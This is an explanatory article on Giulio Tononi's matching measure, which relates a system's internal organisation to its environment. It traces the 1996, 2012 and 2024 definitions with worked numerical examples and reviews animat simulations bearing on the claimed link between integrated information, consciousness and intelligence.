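# Tononi's matching measure and the proposed link between consciousness and intelligence

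## The idea and its first two definitions, 1996 and 2012

Matching is Giulio Tononi's name for the fit between the internal organisation of a system, usually a brain, and the environment it lives in. Tononi is a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, best known for integrated information theory (IIT), a contested theory which holds that consciousness is a system's irreducible causal power over itself. He has defined matching three times. In 1996 he and two colleagues defined it by statistical correlations between neurons. In 2012 he redefined it using the causal structures that IIT identifies with experiences. Most recently, *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (Mayner, Juel and Tononi, 2024) tied it to the richness and variety of the experiences that stimuli trigger. The definitions share a motive but measure different quantities, so a matching score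 means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

Tononi's motive for the matching measure came from brain anatomy. Most connections in a mammal's brain start and end inside the brain. Even in the layer of visual cortex where signals from the eyes arrive, most of the synapses (the contacts between neurons) come from other neurons of the cortex. Neurons also keep firing in sleep and in the dark. The senses therefore provide a limited sample of the world to a large network that is already active. For an animal to see a cup when its retina receives some edges and a patch of glare, that network has to suit a world with cups in it. Tononi wanted to measure how well a brain's network suits the animal's world.

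A measure of matching has to depend on what happens among the parts of the brain when a signal arrives, so it requires a way to measure how the parts of a network depend on one another. Counting the information that comes in through the senses would not be enough, because a camera sensor takes in a great deal of information about a scene but has no internal organisation for the scene to fit.

### Mutual information and neural complexity

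Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the state of one part of a system reduces uncertainty about another part. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If two units switch on and off randomly and independently, the state of one gives no information about the other, and their mutual information is 0. If each is on half the time and both are always in the same state, it is 1 bit. In general, MI(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(AB), where H(A) and H(B) are the uncertainties about each part and H(AB) is the uncertainty about both together.

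Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman used this quantity to describe whole networks in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). Areas of the cortex specialise, and yet they act together in perception and behaviour. Neural complexity, or CN, is high when both hold at once. To calculate it for a network X of n units, one takes every subset of k units, works out its mutual information with the rest of the network, and averages. One then adds up the averages for all subset sizes up to half the network:

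CN(X) = Σ ⟨ MI(Xₖ ; X − Xₖ) ⟩, for k = 1 to n/2

The sum is zero when all units are independent. It is low when all units do the same thing, because then even a large subset shares only one bit with the rest. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* describes the curve between these extremes as an inverted U, which peaks where small groups of units look independent but the whole network departs strongly from independence. In the 1994 simulations, networks with wiring typical of the cortex had high values. Such wiring has dense connections, strong local groups of cells, and two-way links between groups.

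A single measure has to capture both variety and unity because a system can easily have one without the other. During an unconscious seizure, large parts of the brain fire together, with almost no variety. A set of unconnected noise generators has plenty of variety but no unity. The review *Consciousness and complexity* makes this argument against measures that track only how widely synchrony spreads or only the entropy of a recording.

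A toy network of four on/off units shows the effect of averaging. Independent units give a CN of 0. Four units that always agree give 2, one bit for each subset size. If instead the first two units always agree with each other, and so do the last two, but the pairs are independent, each single unit shares 1 bit with the rest. Of the three ways to cut this network into halves, two separate partners and give 2 bits each, while the third separates one pair from the other and gives 0. The average is 4/3, so CN is about 2.33. This is the highest of the three scores, even though the network is two unconnected pairs. Averaging can hide a cut across which no information is shared, and IIT later replaced the average with a search for the weakest cut.

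### Matching complexity, 1996

Neural complexity described a network in isolation. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1996), in *A complexity measure for selective matching of signals by the brain*, extended it to a network that receives signals from outside. Matching complexity, or CM, reflects the change in neural complexity that the signals bring about. The usual way to write it is:

CM = C(total) − C(intrinsic) − C(extrinsic)

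Total complexity is the network's neural complexity while it receives the input, intrinsic complexity is its complexity in isolation, and extrinsic complexity is what the input contributes directly. As an invented example, if a network has a complexity of 6 bits in isolation and 10 bits while a stimulus is present, and the stimulus directly accounts for 1 bit, then CM is 10 − 6 − 1 = 3 bits. Those 3 bits are correlations that appear only when a network with this wiring receives this stimulus. CM subtracts the intrinsic term because otherwise any busy network would score well, and the extrinsic term because otherwise a network that merely copied a richly patterned stimulus would too.

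Tononi and colleagues first tested the measure on a simulated patch of cortex. Its matching complexity was low when its internal wiring was random, and high after they changed the wiring to selectively amplify the correlations that sensory input happened to strengthen. The survey *Neurosciences and 6G* (2020) also records this result. They interpreted a positive score for a single stimulus to mean that a little mutual information between the sensory surface and the rest of the brain sets off a large increase in mutual information among specialised parts within it. This plausibly describes how someone can recognise a cup from a few edges.

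The simulation is a modest test, though. The experimenters changed the wiring in exactly the way the formula measures, so the result confirms that the measure responds as they intended. The network had no task, and a higher score did not have to make it better at anything.

The 1996 measure is also purely statistical. It uses mutual information, which is symmetrical and takes no account of causes. Two units that copy the same outside signal share a full bit even if they aren't connected, and mutual information alone can't distinguish them from two units that drive each other. The extrinsic term partly corrects for this when the common source is the stimulus, but the measure still can't establish causation.

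### From correlations to causes

According to Mayner (2023), in *Integrated Information Theory*, a dissertation from Tononi's group, IIT broke with the earlier approach when it moved from dependencies observed in a system's activity to dependencies that appear under intervention. In principle, an experimenter sets the system's units to each of their possible states and records what follows. Every state gets equal weight, however rarely it normally occurs.

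The theory starts from experience and asks what a physical system must be like to have it. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) gives its current formal version. One calculates how strongly the present state of a set of units specifies the set's previous and next states, and how much of that power the set loses when partitioned at its weakest point. A set that loses more than any overlapping set is a complex, and according to IIT only a complex is conscious. Within a complex, a distinction is a subset of units together with the cause and effect it irreducibly specifies. Texts from 2012 and 2014 call this a "concept". A relation is an overlap between the causes or effects of distinctions, on the same units in the same state. The distinctions and relations of a complex in its present state make up its cause-effect structure. IIT identifies this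 structure with an experience. According to the theory, the structure's form is what the experience feels like, and Φ (phi), the sum of the integrated information of all its distinctions and relations, is the quantity of consciousness. Older versions calculated Φ differently.

A reader can accept the calculation as a description of a network's causal organisation but reject the claim that this organisation is identical to experience. That reader would then have no view about what, if anything, the network feels.

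### Capture minus mismatch, 2012

Tononi (2012), in *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, redefined matching with these tools:

Matching = Capture − Mismatch

The definition compares a system in three conditions. In World, the system interacts with its usual environment. In Noise, it receives unstructured input, such as television static. In Dream, it runs without any contact with the environment. The system passes through many states in each condition, and each state has its own cause-effect structure, so each condition yields a set of structures. Capture is the distance between the World and Noise sets, and it is large when the system responds differently to the regularities of its environment than to static. Mismatch is the distance between the World and Dream sets, and it is small when the system, left alone, produces the kind of activity that the environment would have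 produced in it.

Nobody can carry this out in full for a brain, since the number of subsets to examine doubles with every added unit. The simplified form replaces the sets of structures with something an experimenter can count, the share of time that the system spends in each of its states:

M = D[World, Noise] − D[World, Dream]

Here D is a distance between two probability distributions. Hashmi, Nere and Tononi (2013), in *Sleep-Dependent Synaptic Down-Selection (II)*, give the two conditions for a substitution of this kind. The system must be integrated, and similar states must produce similar cause-effect structures. Only these conditions link the simplified score to IIT. Someone who thinks IIT is false can still compute the score and learn something about a network and its surroundings, but the score alone does not show whether the network is a complex.

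Either term would be a poor measure by itself. A system can reach high capture with no model of its environment if it passes its input straight through, as the camera sensor does, because the world's structure then appears in its states. A music box runs the same routine with or without input, so it can reach zero mismatch despite being insensitive to its environment. To score well on capture minus mismatch, a system has to respond to the world while connected and resemble it while disconnected.

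Tononi compared the reduction of mismatch with learning in Boltzmann machines and with free-energy minimisation. A Boltzmann machine is a network of on/off units that behave partly at random. Training alternates between a phase in which data fix the states of some units and a phase in which the network runs freely. A connection grows stronger if its two units are on together more often with the data than without, and weaker if they are on together less often. On average, the connections stop changing once the free-running network reproduces the statistics of the data, at which point something very like mismatch has reached zero. Free-energy minimisation is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's account of the brain, in which perception and action both reduce an upper limit on how improbable the brain's sensations are under its own model of their causes. Unlike either, Tononi's formula also includes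 a comparison with Noise.

### Two units, worked through

An invented system of two on/off units illustrates the arithmetic. Its four states are 00, 01, 10 and 11. In World, the system spends half its time in 00 and half in 11. In Noise, it spends a quarter of its time in each state. In Dream, the probabilities of the four states, in the same order, are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. In this example, D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities for each state. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no state in common.

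World and Noise differ by 0.25 in every state. These differences add up to 1.0, and capture is half of that, or 0.5. World and Dream differ by 0.1 in every state, for a total of 0.4, so mismatch is 0.2. Matching is capture minus mismatch, or 0.3. The table compares this system with four others in the same World.

| Behaviour of the two units | Capture | Mismatch | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the input; agree 80% of the time when disconnected | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
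| Follow the input; run at random when disconnected (a relay) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Alternate between 00 and 11 whatever the input (a music box) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the input; always agree when disconnected | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Follow the input; always disagree when disconnected | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

In World, the relay's two units share a full bit of mutual information, but all of it comes from the input, so they share none when disconnected. The units in the first row still share about 0.28 bits in Dream, which requires a connection between them or a common source inside the system. Mismatch therefore makes the score depend on internal wiring. The relay does even worse under the full 2012 definition, because two units with no causal link do not form a complex. The pair then has no cause-effect structure to compare, and capture falls to zero as well. Tononi later argued that high matching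 requires high Φ in general.

The table is too favourable to the better systems because its figures assume that the wiring that makes the units agree in Dream has no influence while input is present. In a real system, that wiring would still have an effect. If the first system's units also leaned towards agreement in Noise, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.35, capture would fall to 0.3 and matching to 0.1. Connections strong enough to model the world tend to impose the same pattern on noise, so improving one term tends to worsen the other.

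Matching also depends heavily on how Noise is defined. If the relay is in a dark room, where its input is always 00, and it stays silent when disconnected, its capture against uniform noise is 0.75 and its mismatch is 0. Its matching is therefore 0.75, higher than any value in the table, even though the relay is never active in the room. A Noise condition that keeps each input's average rate of activity and destroys only the correlations between inputs fixes this. In the dark room, the noise input is then also always 00, and the score drops to 0. In the original example the two kinds of noise are the same, because each unit is on half the time.

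### A single neuron, awake and asleep

Hashmi and colleagues used rate-preserving noise of this kind in a simulation of one neuron with six inputs, A to F, each active 10% of the time. In World, A and B are active together 9% of the time. In the noise condition all inputs are independent, so A and B coincide only 1% of the time. Because a single neuron either fires or does not, the distance between its two distributions is the difference between its firing rates in World and in noise. A neuron with equal synapses fired 7.3% of the time in World and 5.5% in noise, a score of 0.018. A neuron with strong synapses for A and B and weak ones for the other inputs scored 0.023. These scores are not comparable with the 0.5 of the two-unit example because, as Hashmi and colleagues warn, the highest possible score differs from one World to another.

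They then changed the World so that B and C coincided as well as A and B. The specialised neuron's score was now 0.021. A day of simulated waking experience strengthened the synapse for C, and slightly strengthened others that had been active by accident. Firing rose to 13% in World but rose by more in noise, to 11.1%, and the score fell to about 0.019. The two units showed the same trade-off, because stronger wiring responds more to everything. In simulated sleep, the synapses that fired without matching feedback grew weaker, the firing rates fell to 11.2% and 8.1%, and the score rose to 0.0312. When more waking replaced sleep, the score fell to 0.0161. Weakening synapses during waking gave only 0.0225, because that day's input did not include the A and B coincidence and the neuron partly lost its response to it.

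Hashmi and colleagues call this score "Matching", but it has no Dream term, so in the 2012 terminology it measures only capture. The simulation assumes that circuits elsewhere in the brain can generate a replay during sleep that resembles input from the world. During sleep, the neuron receives A with B 4.5% of the time, B with C 4.5% of the time, and two accidental pairings 0.1% of the time each. The results therefore support a claim about how sleep could sharpen a neuron's sensitivity to its environment if mismatch in the surrounding brain is already low.

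## How matching is defined now

The current definition has no Dream term either. In their 2024 paper, Mayner and colleagues compare only two kinds of stimuli, those from an environment and uniformly random ones. In 2012 Tononi measured how far apart two sets of cause-effect structures were, whereas matching is now the amount by which the environment's stimuli trigger more structure than random stimuli do. The calculation starts with one stimulus and one set of units.

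### How far a stimulus caused a state

A stimulus, in this definition, is the state of the sensory interface, the part of the environment that acts directly on the system. A short delay later, a given set of units inside the system is in some state. Let p be the probability of that state after that stimulus, and let q be its probability averaged over all possible stimuli. The quantity log₂(p/q), which Mayner and colleagues call connectedness, is large when the stimulus made the state much more likely. It cannot exceed log₂(1/q), the value it would have if the stimulus made the state certain. Dividing connectedness by this ceiling gives the triggering coefficient:

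t = log₂(p/q) / log₂(1/q)

If p is below q, the stimulus made the state less likely, and t counts as 0. Otherwise t lies between 0 and 1.

One simulated unit, called M, switches on when the input contains a short row of active elements. For one such input, M's connectedness is 0.994 bits and its triggering coefficient is 0.830. Dividing 0.994 by 0.830 gives a maximum connectedness of about 1.2 bits. These values imply that M is on about 44% of the time across all possible stimuli (q) and about 87% of the time after this one (p).

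The division adjusts for size, since large sets of units can carry more bits than small ones. If only one stimulus in 256 can produce the joint state of eight units, and it always does, connectedness is 8 bits. A single unit that is on for half of all stimuli can reach only 1 bit. Both get a coefficient of 1 if the stimulus fixes their state. A small group of neurons deep in the brain can therefore get as high a coefficient as a large group near the senses.

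The calculation of q gives every stimulus equal weight, however rare it is in the environment. Otherwise, common stimuli would seem to trigger almost nothing. For example, if M's environment contained so many short rows that M was on 85% of the time, weighting stimuli by frequency would make q 0.85. With p still at 0.87, M's coefficient would drop to about 0.14, although the stimulus would act on M exactly as before.

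The coefficient equals 1 whenever the stimulus guarantees the state, even if nearly every other stimulus would have done so too. For example, a state that follows 255 of 256 stimuli has a connectedness of about 0.006 bits, but its coefficient is still 1. Mayner and colleagues chose this deliberately because they wanted to know whether the stimulus that actually occurred was enough to produce the response. Much of the effect should cancel out in the final score, since random stimuli also trigger such states.

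### Perceptual richness

The triggering coefficient describes causation from outside the system, and a camera sensor would score very high on it. Perception values also take the system's internal organisation into account. Each distinction in a cause-effect structure has an amount of integrated information, φ, which measures how irreducible it is. Its perception value is φ multiplied by its triggering coefficient, t. A relation's perception value is its own φ multiplied by the average triggering coefficient of the distinctions it binds. The sum of all these values is the perceptual richness of the stimulus for that system in that state.

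An invented structure has two distinctions and one relation between them. The distinctions have φ values of 0.5 and 0.4 and coefficients of 0.8 and 0.4, so their perception values are 0.40 and 0.16. The relation has a φ of 0.3 and an average coefficient of 0.6, so its perception value is 0.18. Perceptual richness is the sum of these three values, 0.74, out of a total Φ of 1.2. The remaining 0.46 is structure that the system has in this state but the calculation does not attribute to the stimulus.

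One formula in the paper, meant to cover both distinctions and relations, could lead to an error when reproducing the calculation. It divides a relation's value by the number of distinctions the relation binds, which correctly gives each distinction's share. But adding up the divided values once each would give 0.09 for the relation here and 0.65 overall, while the paper's formula for the total gives 0.74.

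Because the two factors multiply, richness can be close to 0 when either factor is small. According to IIT, the brain has a large cause-effect structure during a vivid dream, but sounds in the bedroom trigger little of it, so t is close to 0. In deep sleep, the same sounds still produce responses in many areas of the brain, but Mayner and colleagues expect almost no richness because, on their account, the neurons can no longer support a structure with high Φ.

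### From one stimulus to a sequence

A system that responded to every stimulus with the same rich structure would not be telling the stimuli apart. Perceptual differentiation therefore pools the structures that a sequence of stimuli triggers and counts each component (a distinction or a relation) only once, at its highest perception value in the sequence. The table shows an invented sequence of two stimuli.

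| Component | First stimulus | Second stimulus | Counted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| b | 0.3 | absent | 0.3 |
| c | absent | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The two stimuli have a combined richness of 2.2, but their differentiation is 1.7 because the second appearance of component a adds nothing. If the second stimulus had triggered a and b at the same values as the first, differentiation would have stayed at 1.1.

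Variety could be measured in other ways, and this measure treats two components that differ only slightly as entirely separate. Mayner and colleagues leave the best measure to future work. They say that no single measure need be correct, since differentiation is an observer's tool, but they do not say the same of Φ.

Matching compares the differentiation of two kinds of sequence:

Matching = max over windows of E[ D(environment) − D(random) ]

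D is perceptual differentiation, E is the average over many sequences, and a window is an unbroken run of at least two stimuli. If pairs of stimuli from the environment have an average D of 1.7, as in the table, and random pairs have an average of 1.1, matching is 0.6. Each pair has only one window, so this example doesn't require finding a maximum across windows.

For a person, television static approximates the random sequence well. Static varies more from frame to frame than a film does, measured by the information needed to describe the pixels. But Mayner and colleagues expect it to trigger little beyond a flickering expanse and perhaps the idea of noise, while a film triggers faces, objects and events, so the film should score much higher.

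A long enough random sequence, however, includes every possible stimulus, so it triggers everything that stimuli can trigger in the system. No environment can trigger more, so in the limit the difference is zero or negative, even for a perfectly adapted brain. This is why the formula uses the window with the largest difference. The problem hardly arises in practice. With an eight-unit interface, a random sequence needs about 1,570 stimuli on average to include all 256 patterns, and with twenty units it needs about 15 million.

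### Two networks in two environments

Mayner and colleagues tested the definition on two simulated networks, B1 and B2, each with 13 on/off units. Eight of the units copy the state of an eight-unit sensory interface. Four detectors above them each receive signals from five neighbouring units and respond to particular patterns. The top unit, M, switches on when any detector does. Sideways and downward connections then reinforce the state the input produced.

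The networks differ only in their detectors. B1's detectors respond to "segments", which are two or three adjacent active units with inactive ones around them (01110, 01100 or 00110). B2's respond to "centred odd" patterns, which have one or three active units in the middle (00100 or 01110).

Both networks' detectors respond to the pattern 01110, which in the paper's example puts the two networks in exactly the same state of activity. Their cause-effect structures still differ, because B1's detector would also have responded to 01100 and B2's would not. According to IIT, the networks would therefore have different experiences, if they had any. To determine what a stimulus triggers, one needs to know both the recorded activity and what the units would have done in other circumstances.

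Each network had an environment designed to suit it. The segment environment often produces rows of two or three active units. The centred-odd environment produces single active units and rows of three. Both contain some background noise. Mayner and colleagues drew 32 sequences of four stimuli from each environment and 32 from uniform noise. They held each stimulus for five time steps so that its effects could reach the top of the network.

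B1 matched the segment environment better than B2 did (p = 0.008) and better than it matched the centred-odd environment (p = 0.002). B2 matched the centred-odd environment better than B1 did (p = 0.012) and better than it matched the segment environment (p = 0.044). Which environment was matched better therefore depended on the network (interaction F(1,124) = 20.23, p < 0.001). There was no significant overall difference between the networks or between the environments. Based on the F value, the interaction accounts for roughly 14% of the variation left after overall differences are removed, so single sequences still varied a great deal.

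Testing each network in each environment was a good choice. Active units contribute more structure than inactive ones in this model, so an environment might score well just by switching more units on. That would tend to raise both networks' scores in that environment, but it would not easily make the two networks score higher in different environments.

The reported estimate differs slightly from the formula. The formula averages over sequences and then picks the best window, while the estimate is described as picking the best window within each trial and then averaging. Picking first raises scores, since the best of several noisy differences will often be positive even when the true difference is zero. But this should raise scores in all four combinations, so it probably did not create the interaction.

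The bigger limits are in the model. Mayner and colleagues designed the wiring by hand, so the measure detected a fit that was there from the start, as with the simulated cortex of 1996. Neither network learned anything or had a task to perform.

They also computed only part of each structure. A 13-unit system has 8,191 subsets that might specify a distinction, and they examined only a selection, such as single units and runs of neighbouring units. They left out every relation that binds more than three distinctions. Even so, one state of B1 had 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations. In another state, relations made up 8.79 of the 8.88 units of integrated information that the paper attributes to one detector. Because relations make up so much of the total, a full calculation could change the scores considerably, and nobody knows whether the ranking would stay the same.

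Finally, they assumed, without checking, that the networks were maximally irreducible. Under IIT, a set of units that is not maximally irreducible has no experience, so there is no perception to measure. The simulation shows that the formulas can detect a built-in fit, but not whether either network would count as conscious under the theory.

### What a high or low score means

The score can be negative, which means that the environment, even in its best window, triggers less variety than random input does. Total darkness would usually score below zero, because an unchanging stimulus adds no new components after the first moment, while random patterns keep adding some.

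A high score is harder to interpret because the formula doesn't normalise for system size. For example, a small network's environment might trigger 1.7 units of differentiation against 1.1 for noise, and a huge network's might trigger 1,000 against 990. Differentiation is 55% higher than under noise in the small network and 1% higher in the huge one, but their matching scores are 0.6 and 10. This isn't a problem when comparing two environments for the same system, but it is when comparing a mouse with a human or a brain with a machine.

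This is partly intentional. Mayner and colleagues give four conditions for high matching: a large complex, a varied environment, strong connections between the two, and an internal organisation adapted to that particular environment. Only the last is fit in the everyday sense. To isolate it, one could divide the score by the differentiation that all possible stimuli together would trigger, a quantity the paper already defines. The result would measure how well a system uses its capacity, but no longer how much the environment means to the system, which is what IIT's proponents want to know.

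The choice of stimuli adds another uncertainty. Real experiments can use only short sequences, so the experimenter must pick ones that represent the environment. Mayner and colleagues suggest that high and fast-growing differentiation is a useful sign of a representative sample. Relying on this sign is risky when measuring matching, because choosing samples for high differentiation also tends to raise the matching score.

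The formula has no term for action or goals either. A system's behaviour can affect the score by changing which stimuli the system receives, but the score does not measure whether the behaviour benefited the system. An animal that gazed at a richly varied scene while it starved could match its surroundings very well. Mayner and colleagues propose extending the triggering analysis to the motor side, where it would measure how far a system's own structure caused a movement. This extension would still not measure whether the movement succeeded.

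### Perceiving something that is not there

High matching also does not guarantee that perceptions correspond to things in the world. Mayner and colleagues show this with a variant of the segment environment in which no process generates rows of three. Two generators each activate two adjacent units at a random position, and sometimes the pairs overlap by one unit and produce 01110. If both generators fire and choose independently among the seven available positions, this happens in 12 of 49 cases, or about a quarter.

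B1 responds to the accidental row of three as it would to a real one. In the paper's example, its activity and cause-effect structure are the same in both cases, so by IIT the experience would be the same too. The same holds when pure noise happens to produce the pattern. Nothing in the environment with two pair generators corresponds to "a row of three" as a unit, but such rows are more common there than in uniform noise, so they can raise B1's matching score.

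Mayner and colleagues think all perception works this way. They see it as an interpretation supplied by the system's wiring, and they expect evolution and learning to favour interpretations that are good enough for survival. On that view, many perceptions in a well-adapted animal will track real causes, but the formula does not measure whether any particular one does. They add that an animal able to act, unlike a passive observer, could discover by intervening that the two pairs move separately, and stop treating them as one object.

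### Changes since 2012, and since 2024

The 2024 formula has no Dream term, so it has no counterpart to mismatch. The 2012 formula gave −0.5 to the two-unit system whose units always disagreed when disconnected, but nothing in the 2024 formula would count that disagreement against it.

Mayner and colleagues expect highly differentiated systems to be able to generate world-like activity, although the 2024 definition no longer measures this ability as the 2012 definition did. They argue that high differentiation requires high Φ, which requires connections that run in both directions throughout the system. Those connections can produce activity from within, as they do in dreams, which are full of people and places. The argument is plausible for brains that have adapted to their surroundings over a lifetime, but two-way connections only make spontaneous activity possible, and that activity need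 not resemble anything outside the system. The B1 and B2 simulation did not test the prediction.

In exchange, the new definition separates what a stimulus caused from what the system did on its own. In 2012, World covered all the states that a system passed through while connected, including daydreams. The triggering coefficient now gives less weight to structure that arose independently of the stimulus. The new definition also takes into account the direction in which the environment differs from noise. Capture was a distance, so the silent relay in a dark room could score 0.75 because darkness is unlike uniform noise. The 2024 definition returns to uniform noise as the comparison but requires more variety than noise provides, and darkness has hardly any.

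The 2024 equations are still current. In September 2026, the Cirelli-Tononi Lab's publication list still included the paper only as a preprint. *Integrated Information Theory: A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists* (Tononi and Boly, 2025) keeps the triggering coefficient and cites the preprint for it.

*Intrinsic cause-effect power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2025) left the formulas for perception and matching unchanged but revised the test for a complex, which affects which systems can have a matching score. A system must now have several possible next states as well as favour one of them. For a single unit that keeps its present state with probability r, the new measure is the smaller of r·log₂(2r) and −log₂(r). It peaks at 0.427 when r is about 0.74 and falls to zero when r is 1. A perfectly deterministic set of units is therefore no longer a complex, so stimuli can trigger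 nothing in it that would count towards matching.

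## Does matching connect consciousness with intelligence?

Tononi used matching in 2012 to argue that animals adapting to a complicated world should tend to become more conscious. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. As a system adapts to its environment, its matching rises.
2. High matching requires many distinctions, because the system has to respond differently to many features of the environment.
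3. A system with limited units and wiring can have many distinctions only if it is highly integrated, which means that its Φ is high.
4. Adaptation to a rich environment therefore tends to raise Φ, and according to IIT more Φ is more consciousness.

Only the last clause depends on IIT being true. Someone who rejects the theory can still ask whether adaptation raises Φ.

Tononi claims that integrated systems have three advantages over collections of separate modules. First, they are economical, because their units can work in combination. Four connected units have 15 subsets that might each specify a distinction, while two separate pairs have 6. Second, they are sensitive to context, since the state of any part can affect the response of any other. Third, they can deal with new questions. For example, a person can work out whether a cup would fit in a coat pocket, without having practised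 that question, by combining what they see with what they remember about the coat.

These advantages give evolution a reason to favour integration, but they do not imply that adding Φ to a system makes it more capable.

### Adaptation without a better fit

The first premise has exceptions. Natural selection favours reproduction, and an animal can reproduce well while responding to very little. A tapeworm, for example, has a very simple nervous system, even though the gut it lives in is chemically rich. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) accept that simple systems can thrive in some niches, and that evolution can select against complex ones if they use too much energy. The premise is more plausible for animals that must tell many situations apart to survive.

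It also needs a mechanism, since no neuron can calculate its own matching score. The sleep simulation by Hashmi and colleagues provides one. Their model neuron has six compartments, each with one synapse for signals from the senses and one for feedback from elsewhere in the brain. During waking, if the neuron fires while both synapses in a compartment are active, both gain 0.01 in strength. During sleep, if the neuron fires while only one of the two is active, that synapse loses 0.001. Both rules use only information available at the neuron, and together they raised its sensitivity to the environment's regularities. A fairly broad range of step sizes gave similar behaviour. *Sleep-Dependent Synaptic Down-Selection (I)* (Nere, Hashmi and colleagues, 2013) found in companion simulations that weakening synapses during sleep could also account for several of sleep's benefits for memory, including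 integrating new memories with old ones.

The model assumes that the right feedback arrives with each sensory signal. It also has only one neuron, so it can't show whether a network's Φ rises as its fit improves.

### What the formulas guarantee

Whether matching requires many distinctions and high Φ depends on how matching is defined. The simplified 2012 score, which uses only the time spent in each state, requires neither. For example, ten separate copies of the best two-unit system from the earlier table, each receiving its own pair of correlated inputs, have a combined capture of 1 − 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.999, and a mismatch of 0. Their score is almost perfect, but no complex among them could contain more than two units. This is why the simplified score is meant only for systems that are already integrated.

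The 2024 definition by Mayner and colleagues guarantees a link between matching and consciousness, because it adds up the integrated information of the distinctions and relations that stimuli trigger. But the link is weaker than Tononi's argument implies, because differentiation pools structures across a whole sequence, whereas Φ belongs to a single state. The integrated information in the structure triggered by one stimulus can't exceed the system's Φ at that moment, so matching can't exceed the number of stimuli in the window multiplied by the average Φ. A matching score of 100 over a window of 1,000 stimuli therefore requires an average Φ of only 0.1. A system could in principle reach that score with small structures that differ greatly from one moment to the next.

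The formulas leave open whether evolution, working with few units, actually produces integrated brains.

### Evolving brains for a falling-block game

Albantakis and colleagues tested this with "animats", simulated creatures controlled by small networks of logic gates. Each animat had eight on/off units: two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden units between them. It moved left or right under a falling block, and had to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Its sensors had a gap between them and detected only what was directly overhead, so it often had to combine successive sensor readings to work out a block's size and direction.

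Each run started with 100 animats without connections and lasted 60,000 generations. Fitter animats were more likely to pass on their genomes, with random mutations. Fitness was the share of 128 blocks that an animat handled correctly. Albantakis and colleagues did 50 runs for each of four tasks and expected the demand for memory to be lowest in Task 1 and highest in Task 4.

| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final fitness | Runs with perfect final fitness | Of these, runs with Φ above 0 | Average correlation of Φ with fitness |
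|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 13 | 6 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 22 | 16 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 0 | – | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 0 | – | 0.50 |

Φ evolved to higher values in Task 4 than in Task 1 (p = 0.004). The reported test statistic implies that a random Task 4 run had higher Φ than a random Task 1 run about 66% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For Tasks 2 and 3 the figures are about 63% and 64%. These are moderate effects. The difference between Tasks 4 and 1 was much larger when Albantakis and colleagues equalized average fitness by comparing Task 1 with only the seven fittest Task 4 runs. But fitness and Φ rose together in Task 4, so the fittest runs also tend to have high Φ.

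The best animats give stronger support for the link. In Task 4, all eight runs that ended above 90% fitness had an integrated complex. The best animat without one handled 115 of the 128 blocks correctly, and the best animat overall handled 125. In Task 1, by contrast, seven of the 13 perfect animats had a Φ of 0.

Albantakis and colleagues calculated Φ, the number of distinctions and the size of the largest complex, but not matching. They therefore tested the link between adaptation and Φ directly, without the two intermediate premises about matching. They also cite work by Marstaller and others, who found that a related quantity increased as animats adapted to a similar task. This quantity is the information that an animat's internal state carries about its surroundings beyond what its sensors currently show. It is a kind of extrinsic matching, since it measures fit from outside and implies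 nothing about consciousness.

One of their control experiments complicates any simple link between Φ and intelligence. When they repeated Task 1 with one sensor disabled, average fitness fell to 82.8%, but Φ evolved to higher values than in animats with both sensors (p < 0.001). Disabling a motor also lowered fitness and raised Φ. The impaired animats needed more memory to solve the same problem. In these experiments, Φ followed the demand for memory more closely than fitness.

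### How much depends on having four hidden units

Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a modular network with a Φ of 0 could solve any of these tasks, given enough units and time steps. A loop lets the same units store and combine information at successive moments. Without loops, a network needs extra units to carry each earlier moment forward, so loops are a large advantage when there are only four hidden units.

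Real brains also face limits, since neurons use energy and wiring takes up space. But experiments with a four-unit limit can't show how strongly the limits on a brain with billions of neurons favour integration. A better test would repeat the tasks with eight, sixteen and more hidden units and a realistic penalty for each unit and connection. If modular animats caught up as soon as the penalty per unit fell slightly, the argument would apply to few real animals.

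The results also depend on the version of IIT. The animats' gates were all deterministic, and under the 2025 revision of the theory a deterministic set of units is not a complex, so every animat would have a Φ of 0. Under the 2014 version, a single unit connected to itself also had no Φ, and the perfect modular animats in Task 1 used such units to store information. Under the 2025 measure, such a unit can have a positive value if it is somewhat noisy. We can't tell whether the trend would hold without repeating the experiment with noisy units.

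### Flexibility after the task changes

Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, tested the claim that integrated systems adapt better to new situations. They introduced blocks of new sizes to integrated and modular animats that had adapted perfectly to one task. The new rules either agreed with the old ones, were neutral to them or reversed them. When the rules agreed, integrated animats lost less fitness at first than modular ones, recovered faster and were still ahead after 30,000 generations. Their conference abstract reports no such advantage for neutral or reversed rules, and gives no figures.

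The 2014 experiments suggest a reason for the faster recovery. Among perfect Task 1 animats, those with integrated brains showed 332 different patterns of behaviour, compared with 44 for modular ones. Mutations could therefore change an integrated brain in many ways without loss of fitness, which gave selection more variants to act on when conditions changed. But this flexibility was across generations, and no individual animat learned anything. Neither experiment therefore shows that integration helps an individual answer a new question.

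### Films and static in human brains

Nobody can compute matching for a real brain, so Tononi's group instead measures neurophysiological differentiation, which is the variety of recorded brain activity. They assume that more varied experiences require more varied activity.

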